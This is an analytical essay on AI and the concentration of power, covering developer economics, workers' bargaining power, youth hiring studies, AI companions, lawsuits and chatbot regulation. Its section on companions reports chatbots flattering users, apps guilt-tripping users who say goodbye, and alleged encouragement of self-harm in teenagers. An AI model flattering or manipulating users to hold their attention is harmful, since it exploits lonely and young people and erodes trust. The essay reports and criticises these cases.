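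Such costs limit the number of firms. Suppose, using invented figures, that customers together pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that each developer has to spend $5 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Six equal firms would each receive $5 billion and break even. If a seventh joined, each would receive about $4.3 billion and lose money. The largest number of equal firms that can break even is the total surplus divided by each firm's cost of staying at the frontier.

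If the market then doubles to $60 billion and the cost triples to $15 billion, only four firms can break even. So a growing market doesn't necessarily make room for more competitors. Growth may even help raise costs, because a larger market gives each firm a reason to spend more on a better model, which its rivals then have to match.

The market would support fewer developers if their shares were unequal. If one developer took half of the original $30 billion, the other half would support three more, making four in all instead of six. However, a firm with other income can stay in the market at a loss, as Google could with its advertising profits. A developer willing to stay some months behind might also spend only $1 billion a year, and would then need only a thirtieth of the market.

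Actual costs are far above those in the example. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though it uses a good part of this compute to serve customers. Anthropic's costs appear to have grown faster than its revenue. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue rose 47%, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which implies that operating costs rose by about two thirds. One quarter does not establish a trend, and those costs include salaries and marketing as well as training.

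### Scarce chips and power

A developer with enough money may still be unable to buy computing capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". When a supplier can't serve everyone, it tends to favour customers who order early, in large quantities and for many years. Nvidia has placed orders like this with its own suppliers. Its commitments to buy parts and capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. A smaller chip designer that needs the same memory must then wait or pay more.

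Electricity and land have a similar effect. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), by the security expert Schneier and his regular co-author Sanders, describes how Saline township in Michigan, with 3,000 people, tried to refuse a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. Local officials voted against it, the developers sued, and the town settled, allowing construction to go ahead. Schneier and Sanders find that local campaigns do best against speculative projects at an early stage and tend to lose to advanced, well-funded ones. If that is right, local opposition may protect the largest companies from some of their future competitors.

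Scarcity is the driver most likely to fade, since high prices encourage others to build. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian report that relays the Financial Times. That is more than any of the four largest spenders plans for 2026. It would add a new owner of compute, but that owner would also be large.

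### Data from users

Users reveal where a model fails when they rephrase a question, reject a suggested line of code or give up. If its terms allow, the developer can use records of this behavior to train the next version, and a better version attracts more users. Search engines grew strong through a similar process, and OpenAI's billion users ought to give it an advantage that no newcomer could buy.

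Anthropic had almost no revenue in 2023 and still caught up with companies that had far more users, which suggests that this advantage is limited. Data may matter more for keeping customers than for gaining a technical lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research report for investors, estimates that a lead on tests of capability loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching supplier doesn't fade in the same way. A bank that has connected a model to its records, trained its staff and satisfied its regulator would have to repeat much of that work to change models. The report gives no measurements of these costs. Its claim is plausible for business customers but is little guide to people who can open a different chatbot in another tab.

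### AI that speeds up AI research

The last driver could matter more than the others, but the evidence for it is the weakest. A developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one before competitors have access to the current one. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a rival and its model lets it work one and a half times as fast. In a year it does what would take the rival eighteen months, so its lead grows to ten months. The resulting better model may then speed up the work again.

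According to PitchBook's research, Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through its own model, Claude, and its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily bring proportionally more discoveries. Experiments also need chips, and writing code faster doesn't increase their supply. Most importantly, several developers have strong models, so their research may speed up together. If one of them had begun to pull away, the lead should be changing hands less often by now, and the median of seven weeks between changes gives no sign of that. However, records of public releases would miss a lead based on models that a developer hadn't released.

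### Open models and falling prices

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap in capability is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month delay hardly matters to a company that wants help with letters and spreadsheets, and the company can switch to an open model if its supplier raises prices or changes its terms. The delay matters much more in hacking or weapons research, where even a short lead can be valuable.

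However, a user of a large open model probably still rents computing power from one of the big clouds, and the supply of open models depends on developers who choose to give their work away and could stop. Schneier and Sanders suggest that running AI on people's own devices could offer a more complete escape. Chinese developers are making strong models smaller and cheaper to run, and Apple and Google already support AI that runs on phones. If most use moved to people's own devices, the data centres might prove unnecessary, like the optical cables that telephone companies laid in the early 2000s. So far, customers are asking for more cloud computing than the providers can supply.

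Competition on price also weakens the leaders. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, a commentary on the Epoch index, the economist DeLong argues that if the top model's advantage over its competitors has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, call the models "basically commodities" that cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months.

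Lower prices benefit users and can spread the use of AI widely, but they can also reduce the number of companies that develop it. In the invented market above, if a price war halved the surplus from $30 billion to $15 billion while staying at the frontier still cost each firm $5 billion, only three firms could break even.

The two essays by Schneier and Sanders seem to conflict. In July 2026 they called the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". In August they asked what to do if two of the most prominent companies turned out to be worthless as investments. The arguments are compatible if influence doesn't depend on lasting profits, since a company can spend investors' money on lawyers, land and election campaigns for years before it fails. But the August essay weakens the July one, because a firm that sells a commodity and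 may soon go bankrupt is unlikely to hold power permanently. Schneier and Sanders also use "existential" loosely, since they describe severe inequality and captured governments without arguing that later generations could never correct them.

Events since August have gone against the prediction of collapse, at least for now. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share sale that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. But investors' enthusiasm does not prove that a business is sound, and three weeks earlier their selling had reduced the value of the four big spenders by about $900 billion.

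### Does a changing leader disperse power?

Turnover among the leading AI companies does limit their power over customers. A law firm that uses Anthropic's model can switch to OpenAI's or Google's if the terms get worse, and that possibility restrains all three companies. Frequent changes of leader also make it harder for any one company to build the decisive advantage that researchers on catastrophic risk fear most.

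People outside the group gain much less from it. If three companies competed for an island's only ferry route and a different one won the contract every two months, the islanders might well get faster boats and lower fares. But if all three refused to carry livestock, the farmers would still have nobody to turn to. AI developers also have interests in common. Schneier and Sanders describe OpenAI and Anthropic as bitter rivals that are "fundamentally on the same side politically", even though each has links to groups that fund opposing candidates. The owners of the compute also stay largely the same. When customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, some of the rent for compute moves from Microsoft and Oracle to Amazon and Google, and all four are among the five companies that own 71% of the total.

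New companies reaching the frontier would be better evidence that control is spreading than changes in rank among the leading companies. The best example is Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and now rivals OpenAI, its founders' former employer. But Anthropic reached the frontier when doing so cost much less, and it had the largest cloud companies as investors and suppliers. Researchers who left Anthropic today to do the same would have to compete for chips with a company that has committed $895 billion.

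Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which he thinks came about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He was referring to the randomness in how a few people come to lead companies that grow so fast. Chance may well explain why he is one of them rather than some other physicist, but fixed costs and scarce chips better explain why there are so few. Those causes will continue whoever is in charge, so there is less reason to expect the concentration to correct itself than if it were an accident.

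Amodei said that warning about risks is against Anthropic's commercial interest. Schneier and Sanders think AI companies profit when people believe their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Both could be true, since the same warning might frighten a cautious customer and excite an investor. Amodei's discomfort, much like Olah's speech at the Vatican, is more useful as an admission than as independent evidence.

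He and his six co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but this would not reduce their control of the company. Under the share structure that Anthropic adopted for its public sale, the seven founders, including Olah, hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share. A separate trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. This arrangement may protect Anthropic from shareholders who would rather it spent less on safety, but it was a deliberate choice, unlike the accident Amodei described. The millions of people whose work or schooling the company's models may change have no vote among the founders or in the trust.

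## Does AI shift power from workers to employers and owners?

Most workers have no vote in the company that employs them or in the one that makes its software. Their influence comes mainly from being able to quit or strike, and from how much that costs the employer. AI could lower that cost, even in years when wages rise.

### Income and power

Power at work is the ability to refuse an instruction, change a rule or leave without facing ruin. Workers with more of it usually earn more, because someone who is hard to replace can both ask for more money and turn down a weekend shift. But higher pay can also come with less power. Suppose a parcel company raises its drivers' pay by 10% and also installs software that plans every route, times every stop and automatically dismisses the slowest drivers. The drivers then earn more but have less say over their day. A civil servant, by contrast, may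 earn a modest salary but have power at work, because her secure contract lets her safely tell a minister that his plan won't work.

AI could shift power away from workers in three ways. It can do their work, which weakens their threats to quit or strike. It can help managers watch and direct them more closely. And it can increase the share of gains that goes to the owners of capital, who can spend them on further automation or political influence.

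### Replacement and the threat to strike

Suppose a strike by an insurer's claims staff costs the company $100,000 a day. If the insurer buys software that can handle 70% of the claims, the same strike costs it about $30,000 a day, and it can hold out more than three times as long. The software only has to be available to have this effect, so the staff's bargaining position could get much worse even if employment stayed the same.

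Automation can also give the workers who remain more bargaining power. Shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading ships by hand, but the remaining dockworkers could still close a port. After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts of the United States won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. Workers keep this leverage as long as they do a part of the job that the rest depends on.

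Unions gain bargaining power by combining many small threats to leave into one large threat. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevented studios from requiring them to use AI. They won this limit while the studios still needed them, which suggests that unions should negotiate over AI early. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes that the people who produce the information AI developers use also bargain together over the terms. That would work better for new material than for old, because a developer that already has a copy of an archive no longer needs its writers.

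### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a supervisor's work. In a warehouse, for example, a handheld scanner records when a worker picks up each item. The software compares her speed with a target, sends her to the next shelf, and warns her or her manager if she falls behind. A human supervisor could do this for a few people at a time, but software can do it for thousands, all day, and the company can raise the target overnight.

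Algorithmic management tools are already common. The OECD's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but some worried that responsibility was unclear, that they couldn't follow the software's logic, or that it did too little to protect workers' health. The survey included software with or without AI, and its respondents were managers rather than the people they manage, so it is better evidence of how widely firms use the tools than of how the tools affect workers.

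*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) sets out economists' standard explanation of why closer monitoring could weaken workers. An employer who can't see how hard people work has to make the job worth keeping. Suppose slacking for a day saves a clerk effort she values at $20 but carries a 10% chance of being caught and dismissed. Losing the job must then cost her at least $200 to deter her, because 10% of $200 is $20. If software raises the chance to 50%, a loss of $40 is enough. The employer can therefore get the same effort with a job only slightly better than her next best option.

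If other jobs are scarce, dismissal hurts a worker more, and her employer needs to offer her even less. Replacement and monitoring can therefore reinforce each other, although neither is bad for workers in every case. Accurate records can prove that a company owes its staff unpaid overtime, or that a supervisor gives the best shifts to his friends. Whether records help workers in this way depends largely on who can see and challenge them.

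### The labour share

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers, calculated as wages divided by output. In the simplest version, the rest goes to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings, software and data centres. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises an economy's output while the labour share falls.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
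| Output | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Labour share | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Total wages | 60 | 63 | +5% |
| Capital income | 40 | 77 | +92.5% |

Workers as a group are slightly richer, but they receive only 3 of the additional 40 units of output, while owners receive 37. Total wages would fall below their original 60 units only if the labour share dropped below about 43% of the new output of 140. Someone who looked only at wages would see a modest improvement and miss that owners' income, which they can use to buy rival firms, fund campaigns or pay for more machines, has nearly doubled.

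The labour share is only a rough guide to power. Some of the 77 units would replace worn-out equipment, and some would go to workers through their pension funds, although pension savers rarely have any say in the companies their fund owns. The labour share could also fall because a country shifted from restaurants to oil production, without any employer gaining more control over its staff.

### Fewer openings for young workers

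Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. They put the gap at 19%, because 89 workers for every 100 at the start is 19% less than 110.

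Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and showed no similar pattern in those where people mainly use Claude as an aid. This is the study's best evidence about the cause, because it is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior work.

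However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. They found that young people in the most exposed fifth of jobs did 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but the difference halved once they accounted for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The payroll data may also exaggerate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large government survey, and the survey result was compatible with no gap.

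### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) think working from home explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. In *The Broken Ladder*, they study 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they consider each factor alone, a large increase in an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they consider both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often to a level they can't distinguish from zero.

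Their explanation is that firms hire beginners partly as an investment. A new analyst asks a lot of questions and becomes useful by watching colleagues, and both are harder when she works from home. The timing also fits, since junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* makes this point.

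The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because software developers and management consultants are highly exposed to both, while electricians and janitors have little exposure to either. The most informative jobs are those exposed to only one, such as bank tellers, who are exposed to AI but can't work from home, and family therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in AI-exposed jobs for young workers whether or not the jobs can be done remotely. Allowing for remote work reduced their 18-point difference only to about 15. They still found an effect of AI exposure when they applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to their payroll data, so the disagreement seems to come largely from the data. Lambert and Schindler use CVs and job advertisements, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the payrolls of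 mostly larger American firms.

Remote work could weaken young workers' position as much as AI could, but it would need a different remedy. The University of Warwick's announcement *New research shows that remote work, not AI* suggests that employers redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. Monitoring software might also make managers more willing to hire beginners they rarely see. Those beginners would earn an income and start a career, but have less freedom in how they worked.

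### No spike in graduate unemployment

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined whether the summer of 2026 was unusually bad for graduate employment, as it should have been if AI were shutting large numbers of graduates out of work. They used the monthly survey behind America's official unemployment rate and looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Because graduate unemployment always rises in summer, they compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

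Fairlie and Wu found no spike in the graduates' unemployment rate. It was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*, a Greek report that relays the Washington Post. Summer rates since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the rate rose by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work, which favours Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

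This result is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop still counts as employed, even though she isn't working in the exposed occupation. The survey also includes few people of each age in each occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect in particular jobs. But it does make it very unlikely that graduate employment in general has collapsed so far.

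None of these studies measures power directly. The payroll records come closest, and they show little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, even for new recruits. If employers had gained much bargaining power, one might expect starting pay in the more exposed jobs to have fallen behind. But wages often adjust slowly, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

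AI may first weaken the bargaining power of people who are still looking for work. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate, had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without an offer when KERA News interviewed her for *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Someone in her position can hardly negotiate over monitoring or weekend shifts. In a survey cited in the same article, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. That belief could lead them to ask for less, even if it is mistaken.

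### Wages when AI can do all the work

Present evidence can't settle what would happen if AI became much more capable. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, offers a model of that case. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes four main assumptions:

- AI can do every kind of economically valuable work, given enough compute.
- For each kind of work, some amount of compute can replace an hour of human labour.
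- Doubling all the work done doubles output.
- The supply of compute keeps growing.

Restrepo writes the second assumption as X = L + Q/α, where X is the amount of some kind of work that gets done, L is the human labour, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α units of compute could earn $15 in their best other use, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $15 for the same work. Wages therefore move towards the value of the compute that could replace people. That value might be high or low, depending on how much compute the work takes and what else the compute could do.

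The labour share then falls towards zero as compute grows. Suppose everyone's work together is worth as much as 60 units of compute. If the economy also has 240 units of compute, people produce 60 of 300 units, or 20%. If compute grows to 5,940 units, people's 60 units are 1% of the total. Their wages haven't fallen in this example.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because compute would have more important uses. People could therefore keep their jobs but lose their leverage. In the economy with 5,940 units of compute, a strike by every worker would reduce output by only 1%. Today a general strike would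 reduce output by far more than the workers' share of income, because power stations, hospitals and lorries would all stop at once.

Restrepo's predictions follow logically from strong assumptions, and he gives no date for when those assumptions might hold. In a published comment, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms and describe his predictions as being about a world with abundant computing resources. Chips and electricity are now scarce. People may also want some services because a human provides them, and no amount of compute can replace a human midwife for a mother who wants a human. A labour share near zero would not determine who is rich, because households could own the compute. The model shows most clearly that steady wages would not prove that workers had kept their power.

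### Work as more than income

Leo XIV would object to this future even if everyone were well paid, because he treats work as more than a source of income (*Magnifica Humanitas*, sections 148 to 164). John Paul II gave the fullest Catholic account of why in *Laborem Exercens*, his 1981 letter on work. He held that the value of work comes first from the person who does it and only then from the product, so labour takes priority over capital. Through work, people develop their abilities, support their families and contribute to a community. A baker who loses her job to a machine and receives a generous pension keeps her income, but she may lose her craft, her colleagues and the knowledge that her neighbours depend on her for bread.

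Being depended on also gives people leverage, so the religious concern about dignity and the political concern about power overlap, but only partly. Medieval landlords depended completely on their serfs, which gave the serfs some leverage, but the landlords hardly treated them with dignity. A retired teacher who looks after her grandchildren may have little economic leverage and a very meaningful life. John Paul II's idea of work is broader than paid employment, so his argument supports protecting useful activity rather than every existing job.

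A common reply to fears about AI's effect on work is that technology also creates new tasks. Few people in 1977 could have predicted how many would later earn a living from websites. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American census data that separate existing firms from new ones to address why job losses tend to become visible before job creation. Researchers can see existing firms shrink before they can count jobs at firms not yet founded. This limitation applies to the payroll study, whose main sample follows a fixed set of firms, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave. New tasks restore workers' leverage only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI. New tasks did restore it after earlier inventions, when people were better or cheaper than the machines, but Restrepo's first assumption rules this out for AI in the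 long run.

Another reply is that AI helps less skilled workers most. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) summarises a large field study of customer-support staff, in which an AI assistant raised average productivity, with much larger gains for novices and lower-skilled workers than for experienced ones. The researchers think the assistant worked partly by spreading the best staff's methods. This could help beginners get jobs and do them well. But if any newcomer can soon match an expert, the expert becomes easier to replace, and the company keeps know-how that used to leave when she quit.

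The hopeful case for automation is that people are freer when they depend less on jobs. A cleaner with another reliable source of income can walk out on an abusive manager, which makes her threat to quit more credible. But the threat gives her bargaining power only while her employer still needs a cleaner and can't cut off her other income.

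## How does AI change family life, and who gains influence over it?

AI can affect family life indirectly, by making jobs less secure. Couples deciding whether to have a child usually want to know if they can pay next year's rent, so job insecurity can affect their decision. It also gives employers more influence over a household. AI can affect family life directly through products that advise, comfort, entertain or watch people at home. These products give influence to the companies that make them, sometimes in a role that a parent, partner or friend used to have.

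### Insecure work and the household

In sections 165 to 169 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV argues that insecure work makes it harder to form and keep a household. This is plausible because a mortgage and a child are both long commitments, and a woman who may soon lose her job has good reason to put them off. If she already has children, she has more to lose by refusing a night shift, so her employer gains some control over when she sees them. If AI is causing the fall in hiring of people aged 22 to 25, it affects them at an age when many first set up home.

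The closest evidence on automation concerns industrial robots. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, by Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, compared American regions where factories adopted more robots with regions where they adopted fewer. Divorce and cohabitation rose in the regions with more robots, and married couples had fewer children, but births outside marriage increased and overall fertility didn't change. The gap between men's and women's incomes also narrowed, so some of the additional divorces may have involved women who could now afford to leave. Language models affect a lot of office work that women do, so their effect on couples could be quite different.

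### How a companion holds attention

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or relative over many conversations. Some companies, such as Character.AI, design companions, but a general chatbot can also become one through use. Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. His father, Matt, told Congress that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and within a few months was Adam's "closest companion", according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*. He said it was always available and always validating.

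Chatbots can end up validating users without anyone planning it. Developers adjust their models partly according to which answers users rate highly, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to flatter users is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

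Other techniques are harder to explain as accidents. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular companion apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at news they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The experiments measured time spent and messages sent, so they don't show that anyone grew attached to the app.

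When people give an AI companion their attention, its provider gains power over them because it sets the companion's personality, memory, price and limits, and can usually change them at will. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role play. Many users complained that a partner had turned cold overnight. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month, so their protests had some effect, but they had no say in either decision.

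An app that remembers a user's conversations is harder to leave. Suppose a man values two years of remembered conversations at $50 a month. An otherwise identical rival that can't import them would have to be $50 a month cheaper before he switched, so his current provider can charge him up to $50 a month more than the rival does.

Both chatbots and human friends can flatter, manipulate or give bad advice, but a single update to a chatbot can change the advice a million people get at once. Suppose a million people a year ask the same chatbot whether to leave their partners, and a new version sways one in a hundred of them. The update would then alter 10,000 households a year, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing.

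### How many teenagers use companions?

In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents about media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person, but four in five users spent more time with their real friends than with companions.

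Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports lower figures. In its autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 American teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The surveys differ mainly because Common Sense Media asked about a broad category of product, while Pew asked about particular uses. Pew's figure is the better guide to how many teenagers confide in a chatbot. About half of the parents Pew surveyed thought their teenager used chatbots, a smaller share than the teenagers themselves reported.

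Both surveys rely on teenagers' own reports, and each covers a single point in time, so they can't show whether a teenager who confides in a chatbot would otherwise have talked to her mother or to nobody.

### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial so far. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

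People who used the chatbot more finished the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers randomised only the kind of chatbot and let participants choose how long to use it, so the randomisation can't show whether heavy use led to loneliness or loneliness led to heavy use.

The randomised comparisons gave less alarming results. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at low levels of use, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is worse than not using one. It also included no children, and average use was only about five minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for hours.

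### The lawsuits

Parents and state governments have made some of the strongest allegations that AI harms children, and courts have tested few of them. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide, sued in 2024, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. Character.AI and Google settled with her in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. The settlement meant that no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

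Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. In October its attorney general released details he had withheld, including chats in which bots allegedly insulted users and encouraged them to harm themselves. The Straits Times notes that the circumstances in which people produced these chats are unclear. The company says it prioritises safety.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true, since the conversation lasted months. A court can use the records to establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to determine what Adam would have done without it.

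Many more cases followed. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency, citing its products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, and that it collects children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action in federal court makes a similar complaint about data. California has consolidated many of the earlier private suits into one proceeding.

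One of the new private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that OpenAI alerted no one. "I was asleep in the same house," his mother said in a statement (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). If the allegation is true, OpenAI had information about her son that she needed and could not get. But a system that alerts parents also has to monitor what children write, and some children have good reason to keep a conversation from their parents.

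### California's limits on providers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on children's chatbots in 2025. He called the interactions it addressed "abhorrent" but didn't want to "effectively ban" young people from using the technology, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. On 10 September 2026 he signed another bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though most of its duties begin on 1 July. An earlier state law already requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to an AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

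Adam's Law limits all four of the provider's powers over a child's companion. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* gives the details:

- **Personality:** companies must take reasonable measures to prevent simulated romance, claims of consciousness, excessive flattery and encouragement of emotional reliance.
- **Memory:** the companion's lasting memory of conversations is off by default, with some exceptions from age 16.
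- **Price:** companies must also try to prevent a chatbot from soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship.
- **Limits:** the default is one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications.

Only a parent or guardian with a linked account can change the default settings, so the law shifts some control from the provider to parents but very little to children. It does little for adults unless a company treats every user as a child instead of checking ages. For example, it would not help a Replika user whose AI partner changes overnight.

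Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost $500 million. Children who suffer certain harms, or their parents, can also sue. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Its support could reflect concern for children, but also the fact that large companies can afford risk assessments and audits more easily than small competitors.

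Newsom signed more than ten child-safety bills that day. One imposes a four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Critics call the package a "First Amendment nightmare", and they have a serious point about Adam's Law, because it regulates what a program may express. Courts may have to decide how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's expressions of love to a child.

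### China's rules and the state

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, almost a year before most of California's duties begin. Five government departments issued them, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also build a time-limited mode for minors.

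Unlike most of Adam's Law, several of the Chinese rules protect adults. Article 8 bars providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that cause emotional dependence or damage real relationships. Just Security, an American law journal, calls the aim reasonable but the rules ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI companion that comforts a widower every evening is catering to him excessively or working as intended.

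Ambiguous rules give officials more discretion. Providers must send safety assessments to provincial authorities before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The regulator's stated aims include protecting national security as well as users, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports. The rules may well reduce manipulation by companies, but they also give the state influence over how AI companions treat people at home.

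### The Pope's address to legislators

Three weeks before Newsom signed Adam's Law, Leo spoke about AI and the family to the International Catholic Legislators Network. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), he called the family "the first school of humanity" and said AI might erode it by reducing relationships to "data and simulations", by filling young minds with content that distorts desire, or by supporting economic models that make family life precarious. AI companions are an obvious example of the first, while the third affects families indirectly, through insecure work. He asked the legislators to strengthen marriage and families and to support parents in educating their children.

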